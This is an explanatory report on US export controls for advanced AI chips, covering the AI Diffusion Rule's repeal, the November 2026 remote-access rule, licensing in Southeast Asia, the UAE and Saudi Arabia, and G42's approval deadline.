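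ChinaTalk's *About That AI Middle East Deal* answers that Chinese factories cannot make enough AI chips for China itself, so every chip sent to the Gulf would leave one fewer at home. The small output of Huawei's Ascend line supports that answer for the next few years, but it is a weaker reply to Smith, who was concerned about the long term. The piece also asks whether David Sacks, then President Trump's adviser on AI, and other opponents of the rule had another plan for keeping large numbers of chips from China or cared mainly about Nvidia's market share.

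Some supporters of the rule's purpose were willing to give up its caps. *America Makes AI Chip Diffusion Deal with UAE and KSA*, a commentary on the Gulf agreements, defends the diffusion rules as protection against Chinese use of the chips, whether through smuggling or remote access, but would accept any replacement that gave the same protection. On that view, the Gulf agreements might turn out better than the rule, depending on their safeguards.

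*AI Arrives in the Middle East*, by the semiconductor research firm SemiAnalysis, stressed the Gulf's capital, its energy and a newly friendly American policy. It reported that the UAE agreement would guarantee an import quota of 500,000 top-tier chips a year, with G42 keeping 20%. If those were B200s, one year's quota would have been about 25 times the Diffusion Rule's three-year cap for the country. SemiAnalysis expected American technology companies to benefit from the new capital, though it also discussed the security risks.

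These disputes were mostly about foreign buyers and China. Whether American companies should have to keep half their computing power at home is a separate question, and it depends more on American electricity than on smuggling. The 50% floor would have limited the total growth of a company that couldn't get power at home fast enough, because every gigawatt abroad would have required a matching one in the United States. It would have had little effect on a company with plenty of sites at home.

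### The decision not to enforce

Companies had until May 15, 2025, to comply. Two days earlier, BIS told its enforcement staff not to enforce the rule and promised to publish a formal rescission and a replacement, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits*. BIS argued that the requirements would have burdened American companies and damaged relations with dozens of countries by treating them as second-tier.

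Formally rescinding the rule took much longer. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2025) received 67 comments on it, and the government's regulatory agenda gave the project a new title beginning with "Rescinding." But the rule's text remained in the regulations. On August 26, 2026, CustomsMobile, a website that reproduces federal trade regulations, still displayed the 25%, 7% and 50% limits, which the bureau had never applied to any company.

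### The draft of early 2026

The Commerce Department worked on a replacement in early 2026. According to press accounts, the draft sorted exports by the size of the installation and set no fixed limit on the share of a company's worldwide computing that could be abroad. Orders of up to about 1,000 GB300 chips would have received a light review. At about 2 kilowatts a chip, including cooling, 1,000 chips would draw about two megawatts, an installation small enough for a university or a single business.

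The heaviest requirements would have applied once one company had more than 200,000 GB300s in one country, or roughly 0.4 gigawatts. The host government would then have had to negotiate terms with Washington, including matching investment in the United States. The UAE had already made investment commitments of this kind in its own agreement.

The Diffusion Rule's 7% limit would have allowed 200,000 chips only for a company with a fleet of about 2.9 million. The draft would therefore have given companies with smaller fleets more room abroad, and even the largest could have exceeded 200,000 if the two governments agreed. The Diffusion Rule would also have required an American cloud company to keep half its own computing power at home, while the draft sought new investment in the United States in exchange for chips going abroad.

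That exchange would have made a gigawatt site slow to plan. An American company can certify its own security and count its own chips, but it can't make a foreign government promise investment, so its project would have waited on talks between two governments about matters far beyond one data center. Owners might have tried to stay under 200,000 chips each by dividing a campus among several companies, so the final wording would have had to specify how BIS treated affiliates.

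The department withdrew the draft on March 13, 2026.

### Serving American buyers first

Senator Jim Banks of Indiana introduced the GAIN AI Act in 2025. It would have made chip sellers offer their most advanced products to American customers before selling them to China or other countries under US arms embargoes. Supporters argued that American companies shouldn't have to wait for chips while Nvidia filled orders from a rival country. Nvidia replied that its foreign sales didn't deprive American customers of chips, and compared the bill to the Diffusion Rule.

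Microsoft supported the GAIN AI Act, although it had opposed the Diffusion Rule alongside Nvidia. The change follows from its cloud business, which would benefit from priority in buying chips but be hurt by limits on where it can build. The bill wouldn't have limited how much computing power American companies placed in friendly countries.

The Senate included the GAIN AI Act in its version of the annual defense bill in October 2025, but the final law, which President Trump signed that December, left it out. In January 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a related bill, the AI OVERWATCH Act, which would let Congress review and block chip sales to China and other adversaries, much as it can with arms sales. It still needed to pass the full House and the Senate. Bills that haven't passed both chambers lapse when the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027.

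BIS has adopted part of the idea without Congress, through a January 2026 policy in the Federal Register that limits a seller's chip shipments to China based on its American sales. Only chips for use in the United States raise the limit, so an American company's purchases for a data center in Abu Dhabi don't count.

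## Who needs a license where since November 2026

The Commerce Department formally repealed the AI Diffusion Rule on November 19, 2026, in a rule that also set the current license requirements. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the Treasury Department and the National Security Council directed and wrote the new rule, although BIS has to administer it. WilmerHale interprets this unusual attribution as a sign that the agencies disagreed about whether to issue the rule.

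### Licenses that depend on where the chips go

BIS restored the license requirement it first wrote in October 2023 for Country Groups D:1, D:4 and D:5. D:1 covers countries that raise national security concerns, and D:4 covers those that raise missile technology concerns, including most of the Middle East. The November rule then added five more countries. The UAE has had separate terms since July 2026. A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026), a law firm's summary, describes how BIS reviews applications for most of these destinations.

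| Destination | Examples | Is a license needed? | How BIS reviews applications |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group D:5 and Macau | China, Russia, Iran, Venezuela | Yes | Presumption of denial, except for some less powerful chips for China and Macau |
| Groups D:1 and D:4 | Saudi Arabia, Qatar, Kuwait, Egypt, Kazakhstan | Yes | Presumption of approval |
| UAE | | Yes, unless the transaction involves only approved companies | Presumption of approval |
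| Five added countries | Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Brazil | Yes, unless the recipient is American | Case by case |
| All other countries | Norway, Germany, India, Japan | No | |

Countries that also belong to the favored groups A:5 or A:6 are exempt from the license requirement for D:1, D:4 and D:5. Israel is exempt for this reason, although it is in D:4.

The last row matters most to a developer looking for a large site. No destination license applies in Canada, Mexico, the United Kingdom, Norway, Switzerland or any member of the European Union. The same is true of Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, India, Australia and New Zealand, and of many countries in Africa and Latin America, such as Kenya, South Africa and Chile. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026), another law firm's summary, confirms that projects in Europe can keep buying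 American chips for ordinary customers.

A favored listing gives no lasting protection. Singapore is in group A:6, and BIS added it anyway.

When BIS reviews an application for one of the five countries, it considers the effect on US security and foreign policy, the strength of the country's own export controls, and how well the country's government works with BIS on enforcement, according to the National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). An applicant can do little about the last two, so a Malaysian cloud company with a clean record could wait longer or be denied a license because of how BIS rates Malaysia's customs enforcement.

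BIS presumes that it will approve a Saudi firm's license application, but it applies no such presumption to a Singaporean firm. American companies, however, need a license in Saudi Arabia but not in Singapore.

### The exclusion for companies based in the United States

In the five added countries, monthly reporting is the only condition the law-firm summaries mention that is specific to the exclusion for American companies. The summaries describe no cap on quantity and no limit on the share of a company's fleet that can be abroad.

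An American company could therefore order 500,000 B200s for a one-gigawatt site in Malaysia without applying to BIS. Under the Diffusion Rule's universal approval, a company would have needed a worldwide fleet of about 18 million H100-equivalents to put that many chips in Malaysia.

The supplier files the reports by the first business day of the month after the transaction. Each report must name the parties and their ultimate parents, the final destination and any additional end users. It must also give the product, its classification, its TPP, the quantity and the date. BIS will get a running record of which American companies are building in these countries and how fast, which it doesn't get for sites in Norway or India. The developer depends on its supplier's reporting, because the exclusion applies only if the supplier meets the requirements.

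The exclusion also no longer applies once the chips change hands, because the license requirement covers transfers within the five countries. An American developer selling its old servers in Johor to a Malaysian company would need a license, even if the original delivery needed none. Moving them to Saudi Arabia would be a reexport and would also need one.

### When an American developer rents from a foreign company

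Developers rent in two ways, and the exclusion treats them differently. In the first, the developer or an American cloud company buys the chips and rents only a building and its power supply from a foreign landlord. The American company is the ultimate consignee because it receives the chips, and the landlord's nationality does not affect whether the exclusion applies.

The harder case is a foreign cloud company that buys the chips, installs them in its own data center and rents the computing to an American developer. The National Law Review describes the exclusion as covering transactions in which the ultimate consignee *or* the end user is American. The foreign cloud company is clearly the consignee, so the exclusion can apply only if the American tenant counts as the end user.

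A developer that uses chips abroad remotely is unlikely to count as their end user under the EAR's general definition. Part 748 defines an end user as the person abroad who receives and ultimately uses the item. A developer whose engineers log in from San Francisco uses the chips but doesn't receive them, and it may have nobody abroad.

BIS's explanation of a different provision supports the narrow reading. The older rule on Chinese buyers covers chips "for an entity" based in a D:5 country. In the preamble to the November rule, which Holland & Knight quotes, BIS argued that these words cover more than "ultimate consignees or end users" and include a company that rents most of a data center's capacity. If "end users" already included companies that only rent, BIS would not have needed the broader wording to cover them. BIS's summary of the exclusion describes it as covering chips "destined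 to" American companies, without the words "for an entity."

A foreign cloud company can still argue that its customer is the end user, because BIS calls the renter a "remote end user" in the same passage. An American developer that rents an entire cluster under a long contract fits that phrase well. The argument would be weaker if the developer shared the site with local customers.

The purpose of the rule counts against the cloud company, though. BIS worries that chips in these countries will reach Chinese users, and a foreign owner can resell its chips or rent them to someone else when the American contract ends. The exclusion probably does not cover a foreign owner's purchase if the tenant only rents computing from it, and a careful supplier would apply for a license or ask BIS for a ruling before shipping.

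The practical remedy is to change who buys the chips. A developer could buy them itself, but at the price reported for Humain's order, 100,000 Blackwell chips would cost nearly $3 billion, which it would have to pay up front instead of as rent over several years. It could also ask an American cloud company to buy them. OpenAI and Anthropic already rent mostly from American cloud companies, so the problem arises mainly when a developer wants to use a foreign partner's money.

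### Buyers based in China and other embargoed countries

BIS's guidance of May 31, 2026 made clear that the headquarters test for buyers from Macau and the D:5 countries still applied despite the decision not to enforce the Diffusion Rule. *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (Wise, 2026), a commentary from the law firm Crowell & Moring, traces the requirement to November 17, 2023, and concludes that it remains in full force.

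In the November rule, BIS went well beyond its May guidance. It now says the 2023 requirement has always applied when a Chinese company is the indirect purchaser, is a data center's only remote user, or accounts for more than half of the center's computing. BIS added that companies that read the requirement more narrowly "should submit a voluntary self disclosure."

That claim has drawn some of the sharpest criticism of the rule. The National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) mocks it as a retroactive ban. According to the article, companies across Southeast Asia built data centers for Chinese customers believing that renting was legal, because the 2023 text never mentioned rented computing. Morrison Foerster calls BIS's assertions about past projects contestable. BIS's own advisory opinions of 2009 and 2014 are good evidence for the critics. Katten advises companies to speak to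 a lawyer before they disclose anything.

### Data centers that serve Chinese companies

The new control on data centers has a threshold of 12 million TPP for restricted customers, equal to about 300 B200s. A one-gigawatt site filled with B200s has about 20 billion TPP, so its operator would cross the threshold by renting 0.06% of the site to these customers.

The control covers data centers anywhere in the world, including Norway and India, that serve companies from arms-embargoed nations. CyberScoop's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026) described it much more narrowly, as a restriction on sales to data centers in those nations.

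Two examples show how the data center control differs from the headquarters test. If a Chinese company rents 600 of a data center's 1,000 H100s, it uses about 9.5 million TPP. That is below the new threshold, but BIS would apply the headquarters test because the company accounts for 60% of the computing. If a Chinese company rents 400 of the 100,000 B200s at another site, its share is far less than half, but the data center control applies because the company uses 16 million TPP. BIS reviews applications under the data center control case by case, whereas it presumes denial for direct sales to Chinese companies.

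The control also covers a data center's indirect customers. A license may be necessary if the direct customer is a Singaporean or American company that trains models for a Chinese company or provides models to one. A frontier developer that sells access to its models worldwide is such a customer. Few companies would use a chatbot enough to occupy 300 B200s, but the data center's owner may still ask the developer to show that none of its Chinese-owned clients comes close to that level.

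WilmerHale points out that BIS made no exception here for American operators. Amazon or Microsoft can install chips in Singapore without a license, but will need one if it rents more of that capacity to a Chinese company than the limit allows. Large cloud companies are especially exposed because BIS counts linked data centers together. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026), it is unclear whether an operator must also add up the computing it provides to separate Chinese customers. For example, ten unrelated customers with 100 B200s each would use 4 million TPP apiece, which is under the limit, but 40 million together, more than three times the limit.

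### One large order in five countries

The table compares four hypothetical buyers that each want 100,000 B200s, enough for a site of about 200 megawatts. The first two are American developers that buy the chips themselves. Only the first is on the UAE approved list, the supplement to the EAR that names who may receive advanced chips in the UAE without a license. The third is a cloud company from the host country that is not on the UAE list and will rent the chips to an American developer. The fourth has an ultimate parent in China. The comparison is based on the assumption that none of the first three will serve restricted customers above 12 million TPP.

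| Site | US developer on the UAE approved list | US developer not on the list | Local cloud company renting to a US developer | Chinese-owned firm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Norway | No license | No license | No license | License, denial presumed |
| Malaysia | No license, monthly reports | No license, monthly reports | Probably a license, case by case | License, denial presumed |
| UAE | No license if every party is on the list | License, approval presumed | License, approval presumed | License, denial presumed |
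| Saudi Arabia | License, approval presumed | License, approval presumed | License, approval presumed | License, denial presumed |
| India | No license | No license | No license | License, denial presumed |

The American developer on the list needs a license in only one of the five countries, and the unlisted developer needs a license in two. The local cloud company probably needs a license in three, although the same American engineers would use the chips. The Chinese-owned firm needs a license in all five.

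In Norway and India, only the Chinese-owned firm needs a license, so an American developer can choose its partner there on price. In Malaysia, the developer can avoid a license by buying the chips itself. In the UAE, every party to the transaction has to be on the list. In Saudi Arabia, the license requirement applies no matter who buys the chips, so xAI and Humain would need a license for their planned data center.

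A presumption of approval helps, but it doesn't determine how many chips the government approves or when. The approval Humain received in November 2025 covered only about a seventh of the chips that a 500-megawatt site would hold.

Even for the Norwegian site, the supplier must check how the data center screens its customers. The supplier must also tell the recipient in writing that a later change to a restricted use would need BIS authorization.

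### What a developer would lose by moving its headquarters

For most sites, the license requirement depends more on who owns the buyer than on where the chips will be installed. If an American developer moved its parent company to London or Singapore to escape conditions imposed in Washington, it would still need no destination license for Norway or India, because no company based outside Macau and the D:5 countries needs one there. But it would now need a license to build in Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, and BIS would review its orders there case by case.

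A developer might be able to avoid this loss. BIS's wording covers companies that either have their headquarters in the United States or have an ultimate parent that does. Under a literal reading, a developer could move its parent company to London, keep its operating company's headquarters in California, and still qualify. BIS might object that the California office was a headquarters in name only, and it can change the wording without notice.

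The penalty for leaving the US is therefore small today, since a company based in London could still buy chips for most of the countries where developers might build. The government could increase it by adding countries to the list of five. Companies that had left, and their foreign competitors, would then need a license to build in the added countries, while American companies would only have to report more. But adding India or Norway would annoy a friendly government, and BIS justified the first five by the risk that chips would be diverted, which would be harder to argue for Norway.

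### Objections, doubts and developments since publication

The case for choosing the four Southeast Asian countries rests mainly on trade data. According to the National Law Review's commentary, Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became top-ten importers of advanced AI chips as American controls closed the Chinese market. This doesn't explain the choice of Brazil, which BIS grouped with the other four as countries with a "higher-than-normal risk of diversion." *Washington Tightens AI Chip Controls in Five Countries, but Enforcement Questions Remain* (2026), from the little-known news site Bureaucracy Times, also raised questions about the selection.

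Singapore's Prime Minister Lawrence Wong said on November 17 that the vast majority of chips recorded as sales to Singapore never enter the country. HeadTopics' *US Tightens AI Chip Exports to Singapore and Malaysia* reports that Singapore accounted for 22% of Nvidia's revenue from chip sales, while only 1% of the chips were used there. Wong's point is fair about use in Singapore but weaker as a defense against diversion, because ordering through a Singapore office for delivery elsewhere is a common way to hide the final buyer.

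Wong also offered to help American officials inspect companies in Singapore, and said that his government knows how the chips in its data centers are deployed. Officials had already inspected Megaspeed in June 2025, a Singapore-based data center company that local police and customs were investigating over possible false declarations about server purchases. Malaysia's trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, told data center operators to comply with the new rule. Malaysia has attracted nearly $100 billion of data center investment since 2021, and analysts warned that tighter scrutiny could slow it.

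Inspections work better against smuggling than against remote use. An officer visiting a data center can count the servers and compare them with the shipping records, but cannot see whether a remote user is in Jakarta or Shanghai. For that, BIS relies on the operator's customer records and on suppliers, which lose a sale if they ask too many questions. Holland & Knight reads the rule as requiring companies to check who controls a customer as well as who owns it, and control is harder to establish from a company register.

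Data centers that were already providing a "significant volume" of computing to Chinese companies must have a license by February 17, 2027, or face future export restrictions. BIS did not define "significant volume" for this purpose, though A&O Shearman thinks it reasonable to expect it to include anything above 12 million TPP. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer stresses that applying by the deadline isn't enough. BIS has 90 days to decide an application and can pause the count. The transition period is no longer than that, so even an operator that applied on the first day could miss the deadline.

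Katten found a contradiction in how BIS treats commercial recommender systems, the software that ranks products or posts for shoppers and social media users. BIS exempted computing used only for these systems if the supplier files a report, but wrote in the preamble that their operators may continue for 90 days and then need a license.

BIS has also put seven intermediaries from Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand on the Entity List, according to Libnanews' Portuguese-language report *Como as restrições dos EUA mudam para os clientes*. Three have Megaspeed in their names. The listing means they need a license for any item subject to the EAR, and BIS presumes that it will deny these licenses. An American developer that had ordered servers through one of the seven would have to find another supplier, but the listing doesn't shut down equipment that is already running.

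Companies have until January 19, 2027, to comment on the rule, and foreign cloud companies have good reason to raise the question of American tenants. American developers face a larger uncertainty from the White House. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer noted on November 27 that the president had recently spoken about possible restrictions on data centers that American companies operate abroad, and that it was unclear how his comments might become policy.

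## How approvals for the UAE and Saudi Arabia have worked

In October 2023 BIS extended its license requirement for advanced AI chips to Country Group D:4, which then included both the UAE and Saudi Arabia. Sellers still need a license for every shipment to Saudi Arabia, but eight American companies can now bring chips into the UAE without applying for one.

### Microsoft's licenses

Microsoft was one of the few companies to get licenses for the UAE under President Biden. In a November 2025 post about its Emirati investments, Microsoft said it had installed the equivalent of 21,500 A100s under those licenses, in a mix of A100s, H100s and H200s. The A100, Nvidia's predecessor to the H100, has about a third of the H100's TPP. If Microsoft converted by TPP, all its AI chips in the country were equivalent to about 6,800 H100s, or 0.4% of what OpenAI was using worldwide at the end of 2025.

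Microsoft described the license conditions only in general terms, as covering cybersecurity, national security and technology. It gave more detail about the Intergovernmental Assurance Agreement, a contract it signed with G42 in April 2024 after consulting both governments and members of Congress. The agreement requires both companies to meet or exceed American standards for physical security and cybersecurity, export controls, data protection, responsible AI and customer checks. Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42 at the same time, and Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, joined G42's board. Hawkins reports in *US approves sale of 35,000 AI chips to UAE's G42, Saudis' Humain* that G42 cleared the way for that deal by promising to divest from Huawei.

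In September 2025 the Trump administration approved another 60,400 A100-equivalents for Microsoft, this time as GB300s. Measured by total processing performance (TPP), that is about 7,500 GB300s, which would draw about 15 megawatts. Smith told Reuters in early November that Microsoft had not yet shipped them and would do so "in a matter of months," according to Middle East Online's *Microsoft announces $15.2 billion AI investments in UAE*.

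The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had also tried a broader kind of approval. Its *Expansion of Validated End User Authorization* let the agency approve a trusted data center in advance for nearly all the controlled goods the center needed. BIS abolished this authorization in November 2026, according to Holland & Knight.

### The framework of May 2025

The United States and the UAE agreed on a framework for technology cooperation in May 2025, during President Trump's visit to the Gulf. A draft set a quota of 500,000 chips a year, according to anonymous sources in a Reuters report carried by Malay Mail (2025). G42 would get 100,000 of them, and American companies such as Microsoft and Oracle would share the rest. The arrangement would run at least through 2027 and perhaps until 2030.

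The White House announced the investment terms. According to KSL's *UAE deepens AI links with US after past curbs over China*, the UAE committed to "invest in, build, or finance" American data centers at least as large and powerful as those in the UAE. It also promised to align its national security rules more closely with Washington's and to prevent the diversion of American technology.

A full year's quota of chips would fill about one gigawatt of data center capacity, so the UAE would have to support another gigawatt in the United States for each year it used the full amount. The Diffusion Rule's 50% floor would have set the same one-to-one ratio for an American cloud company. Under the Gulf framework, the host country is responsible for the matching capacity, so the American company can build abroad without adding any at home.

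### The first licenses under the framework

The Commerce Department took several months to turn the framework into licenses. In October 2025, Bloomberg reported that BIS had approved several billion dollars' worth of Nvidia chips for Oracle and other American customers (republished by NDTV as *Trump Team Approves Nvidia Chip Sales For US Projects In UAE*, 2025). A US official told Bloomberg that the approvals came after the UAE had made concrete plans to invest an equal amount in the United States.

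Emirati companies did not get approval until November 19, when the Commerce Department approved chips for G42 and for Saudi Arabia's Humain. The table converts the amounts to H100-equivalents by TPP, assuming a GB300 has about 40,000 TPP.

| Approval | Recipient | Amount | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Microsoft, in the UAE | 21,500 A100-equivalents | about 6,800 |
| September 2025 | Microsoft, in the UAE | 60,400 A100-equivalents | about 19,000 |
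| Reported October 2025 | Oracle and other American customers, in the UAE | Several billion dollars' worth | about 89,000 per $1 billion |
| November 2025 | G42, in the UAE | Up to 35,000 GB300-equivalents | about 89,000 |
| November 2025 | Humain, in Saudi Arabia | Up to 35,000 GB300-equivalents | about 89,000 |

The October row uses Business Recorder's reported price of about $1 billion for 35,000 Blackwell chips, and the row may include Microsoft's September licenses.

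These approvals covered far fewer chips than the reported quota. G42 got approval for about a third of the 100,000 chips a year that the draft had set aside for it. If "several billion dollars" meant $3 billion, the American companies got approval for about 105,000 chips, roughly a quarter of their yearly share.

Officials had spent months negotiating over the risk that China would benefit, according to Hawkins. The agreements with both countries included terms against diversion, and Humain publicly promised not to buy Huawei equipment. Some national security officials in the administration still objected that the Gulf states kept close ties with Beijing. Bloomberg's sources on the approvals would not give the specific security conditions.

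### What the July 2026 rule changed

On July 10, 2026, BIS replaced most of this case-by-case licensing for the UAE. The Federal Register rule *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* removed the country from Country Groups D:4 and D:3, the latter of which covers chemical and biological weapons concerns, and added it to A:5, the group for the closest US export control partners.

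That move alone would have ended the destination license for AI chips, because BIS exempts A:5 countries. BIS therefore kept the requirement for the UAE by name and waived it only for recipients on a new list, Supplement No. 8 to Part 740. The list has three parts:

- UAE government agencies, including the armed forces, but not state-owned companies or government contractors.
- G42 and Core42, its cloud computing company, until April 6, 2027.
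- Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI, with their subsidiaries and no expiry date.

A shipment needs no license if its ultimate consignee and all its end users are on the list. BIS left the purchaser out of this test, so an unlisted investor could apparently pay for chips that Oracle receives. The rule does not limit the quantity of chips or require regular reports on them.

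Approval of an American company covers its subsidiaries but not its parent, so xAI's listing doesn't cover SpaceX, which now owns it. BIS named only three G42 companies (the holding company, G42 Cloud Technology and Core42), so any other G42 subsidiary that took delivery of chips would probably need a license.

The eight American companies, but not G42 or Core42, may also use License Exception Strategic Trade Authorization, a standing permission for many military and dual-use goods. BIS said this would let them import security equipment for their data centers, such as thermal imaging cameras.

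A place on the list doesn't override the controls on end uses and end users, according to Morgan Lewis' *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026). Those controls now include the November limit on computing for Chinese companies. Morgan Lewis also notes that MGX, Abu Dhabi's AI investment fund, must still apply for licenses, although BIS wrote that it intends to review applications involving MGX favorably.

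BIS expected the rule to reduce license applications by about 50 a year across all products. The companies gain more from avoiding delay than from avoiding paperwork. *U.A.E. Rewarded With Coveted AI Chips for Supporting U.S. War in Iran*, a Wall Street Journal article republished by Hindustan Times, described the earlier process as laborious and often delayed, and said it could take months.

### Anthropic and other unlisted companies

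Anthropic was not on the list in July or in the August 26 copy of *Supplement No. 8 to Part 740* (2026) from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). EnterpriseAM's *Will G42 become a US company?* (2026) still counted eight American companies on November 4. BIS gave no reason in the rule for choosing those eight.

Anthropic can probably still rent computing capacity in the UAE. Microsoft already uses its chips there to offer customers Anthropic's models. Renting would be a problem only if BIS counted remote customers as end users, because a shipment needs a license if even one of its end users is unlisted.

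BIS is unlikely to require every cloud customer to be on the list. Microsoft and Amazon sell cloud services to many businesses, so that requirement would make the exemption almost useless to them. The EAR's general definition of an end user as someone who receives the item also supports applying the requirement only to companies that take delivery of the chips. Anthropic would need its own approval if it wanted to take delivery of chips itself.

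Any company can ask to join the list by requesting an advisory opinion, a formal answer from BIS on how the rules apply. The Secretary of Commerce must decide within 30 days, after consulting the Secretary of State and the president's national security adviser. BIS then has five days to notify the company and, if the request is approved, to start adding it to the list.

The 30-day limit is shorter than the 90 days for a license, but BIS didn't provide for automatic approval if the Secretary misses the deadline. For companies in the UAE that want to use the broader license exception, BIS will weigh American security and foreign policy interests, including the applicant's compliance record. BIS gave no separate standard for companies that want only chips.

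### What a lapse of G42's approval would do to Stargate UAE

Stargate UAE is a one-gigawatt data center project for OpenAI and the first phase of the five-gigawatt campus that G42 leads in Abu Dhabi. When the partners announced it in May 2025, they planned for G42 to build the site and for OpenAI and Oracle to operate it. Nvidia, Cisco and SoftBank are also partners, according to EnterpriseAM's *A chip deadline and a war will test how much of its* (2026).

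OpenAI and Oracle would keep their own approvals if G42's approval expired on April 6, 2027. The effect on the site would depend on who takes delivery of the chips and who else uses them there.

| Who receives the chips | License needed before April 6, 2027? | License needed after a lapse? |
|---|---|---|
| Oracle or OpenAI, with G42 supplying only the building and power | No | No |
| Oracle, with G42 taking some of the servers for its own use | No | Yes |
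| G42, which rents the computing to OpenAI | No | Yes |
| An unlisted Emirati company, which rents the computing to OpenAI | Yes | Yes |

If G42 only supplies the building, OpenAI's site is safe from the deadline. If G42 takes some of the servers, Oracle could limit the damage by ordering its own chips separately, so that every end user in its shipment is listed.

A lapse in G42's approval would affect OpenAI most if G42 owns the chips. Each new delivery would then need a license, which could bring limits and delays even though BIS presumes approval for the UAE. Installed chips could stay, because the approval covers receiving chips and BIS hasn't said that a lapse would require G42 to return them. G42 could also transfer its servers to OpenAI or Oracle without a license, since both would still be on the list. The lapse would make it harder to fill the rest of the site, which was only partly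 full in April.

The draft framework reportedly assigned 80% of the chips to American companies and the rest to G42. If the chips are divided that way, a lapse would put only G42's share back under licensing, so most of the American capacity planned for the UAE would probably be unaffected.

BIS could also change the American companies' status, since it can amend the list without notice, and a dispute serious enough to end G42's approval might lead it to review the others. OpenAI is better protected than G42 because its approval has no end date, but neither company has a contractual right to keep its approval.

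### What it would take for G42 to become a US company

In the rule's preamble, BIS said that G42 and Core42 will have to apply to keep their status if they "fail to become U.S. companies" by April 6, 2027. The regulation itself doesn't mention this ownership requirement. It ends their approval automatically on that date unless BIS gives notice otherwise, so even if G42 changed its ownership in March, it would be wise to get written confirmation from BIS.

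Morgan Lewis notes that BIS didn't define what counts as a US company under the clause. Egan, Leiter and colleagues, in *BIS Liberalizes Export Licensing Rules for Shipments to the UAE*, give the deadline as April 10, but the date in the rule is April 6, 270 days after the rule took effect.

Export control lawyers told EnterpriseAM that they had never seen such language. G42 might only have to incorporate in an American state, or it might have to sell a majority stake to Americans. It might also be able to put its most sensitive business under a separate American board.

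Reports differ on what G42 will do. In July, sources told the Wall Street Journal that Emirati officials had indicated a plan for mostly American ownership, and in September Bloomberg reported exploratory talks about a majority sale. June Park, a political economist at Singapore Management University, told EnterpriseAM in October that Abu Dhabi was more likely to try to keep its status without restructuring than to restructure. G42 has said only that it already has American shareholders and subsidiaries and keeps reviewing its options.

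Becoming an American company would damage one of G42's main products, "sovereign AI," which is computing that governments in the Middle East and Africa can use without giving up legal control over their data. American law enforcement can get a warrant for data that an American company holds anywhere in the world. Andrew Leber, a political scientist at Tulane University, told EnterpriseAM that American ownership would "fatally compromise" G42's sovereign AI pitch.

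With an American headquarters or parent, G42 would also qualify for the November rule's exclusion and could expand in Southeast Asia on the same terms as Microsoft.

The deadline gives Washington a way out if problems arise, such as evidence that AI technology is reaching China. EnterpriseAM offers two other explanations. The administration may want something to trade in wider economic talks, or a stake in G42 like the one it took in Intel. The UAE has some leverage because Microsoft and the American investment firm Silver Lake own shares in G42, and Emirati funds have invested in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI.

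If G42 applies instead, it should do so by March 2, 2027, to leave 30 days for the decision and five for the notice before its approval ends.

### Saudi Arabia and xAI's plan with Humain

In November 2025, Saudi Arabia's Humain received approval for the same number of chips as the UAE's G42. Saudi Arabia has since fallen behind. It remains in Country Group D:4, and the UAE rule issued in July doesn't mention it. Morgan Lewis expects that rule to be the template if Washington offers similar treatment to other Gulf countries.

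Park gave EnterpriseAM several possible reasons for the gap. The UAE has been a Major Defense Partner of the United States since September 2024, a status only India shares. BIS also keeps an export control officer in the UAE, which may make it easier for Washington to judge Emirati compliance. Park gave less weight to timing, although the UAE signed its framework six months before Saudi Arabia signed an AI agreement.

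Ties to China don't clearly distinguish the UAE from Saudi Arabia. Huawei has run a cloud service in Saudi Arabia since September 2023, and large Emirati state funds still invest in China.

Park contrasted the UAE's standing status with Saudi Arabia's license, which BIS can revoke and which "may be ephemeral." The contrast is fair for the eight American companies but less so for G42, because a license generally runs for four years and G42's approval was for less than nine months. G42's main advantage over Humain is that it can order any number of chips before the deadline.

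Humain's license covers about 6% of the 600,000 chips that it said it planned to buy. Together, the approved chips could fill about 70 megawatts of the 500-megawatt data center that Humain plans with xAI.

The companies made the plan public in November 2025, and the Commerce Department's announcement that day approved chips for Humain but none for xAI. The July 2026 list applies only in the UAE, so the Saudi site depends on further licenses. xAI could fill a site of the same size in Abu Dhabi with chips without applying for licenses, which gives it a reason to build there first if it can find the power and a building.

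### The war with Iran and the World Liberty investment

BIS cited the UAE's conduct in the war with Iran as one reason for the July rule. It wrote that the country "played a key role advancing U.S. interests during Operation Epic Fury," the American and Israeli campaign that began in February 2026. According to the Wall Street Journal, the UAE carried out dozens of airstrikes and intercepted hundreds of missiles. Emirati officials then asked the White House directly for better export status.

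Critics point to another possible motive. Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed al Nahyan is the UAE's national security adviser, the president's brother and the chairman of G42. Four days before Trump's second inauguration, he and others agreed to invest $500 million in World Liberty Financial, the Trump family's cryptocurrency company, for a 49% stake. In his financial disclosures, Trump reported receiving $263 million from the sale.

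Representative Sydney Kamlager-Dove, a California Democrat, said at a House hearing in July that the arrangement "smells like it could be an illegal pay-to-play scheme." The White House has denied any conflict of interest. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, told the committee that he hadn't discussed chips for the UAE with the Trump family or World Liberty executives. He spoke only about his own conversations, and the Wall Street Journal reported that Emirati officials lobbied the White House directly.

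The public record doesn't settle whether the World Liberty investment helped the UAE get better access to chips. The UAE had sought more chips since the Biden administration, and the war is a plausible reason for the timing of the July rule. Humain got the same treatment as G42 in November 2025, which suggests that the investment didn't earn G42 any extra chips at that point. None of this rules out that the investment helped, and only the UAE got the better status in July.

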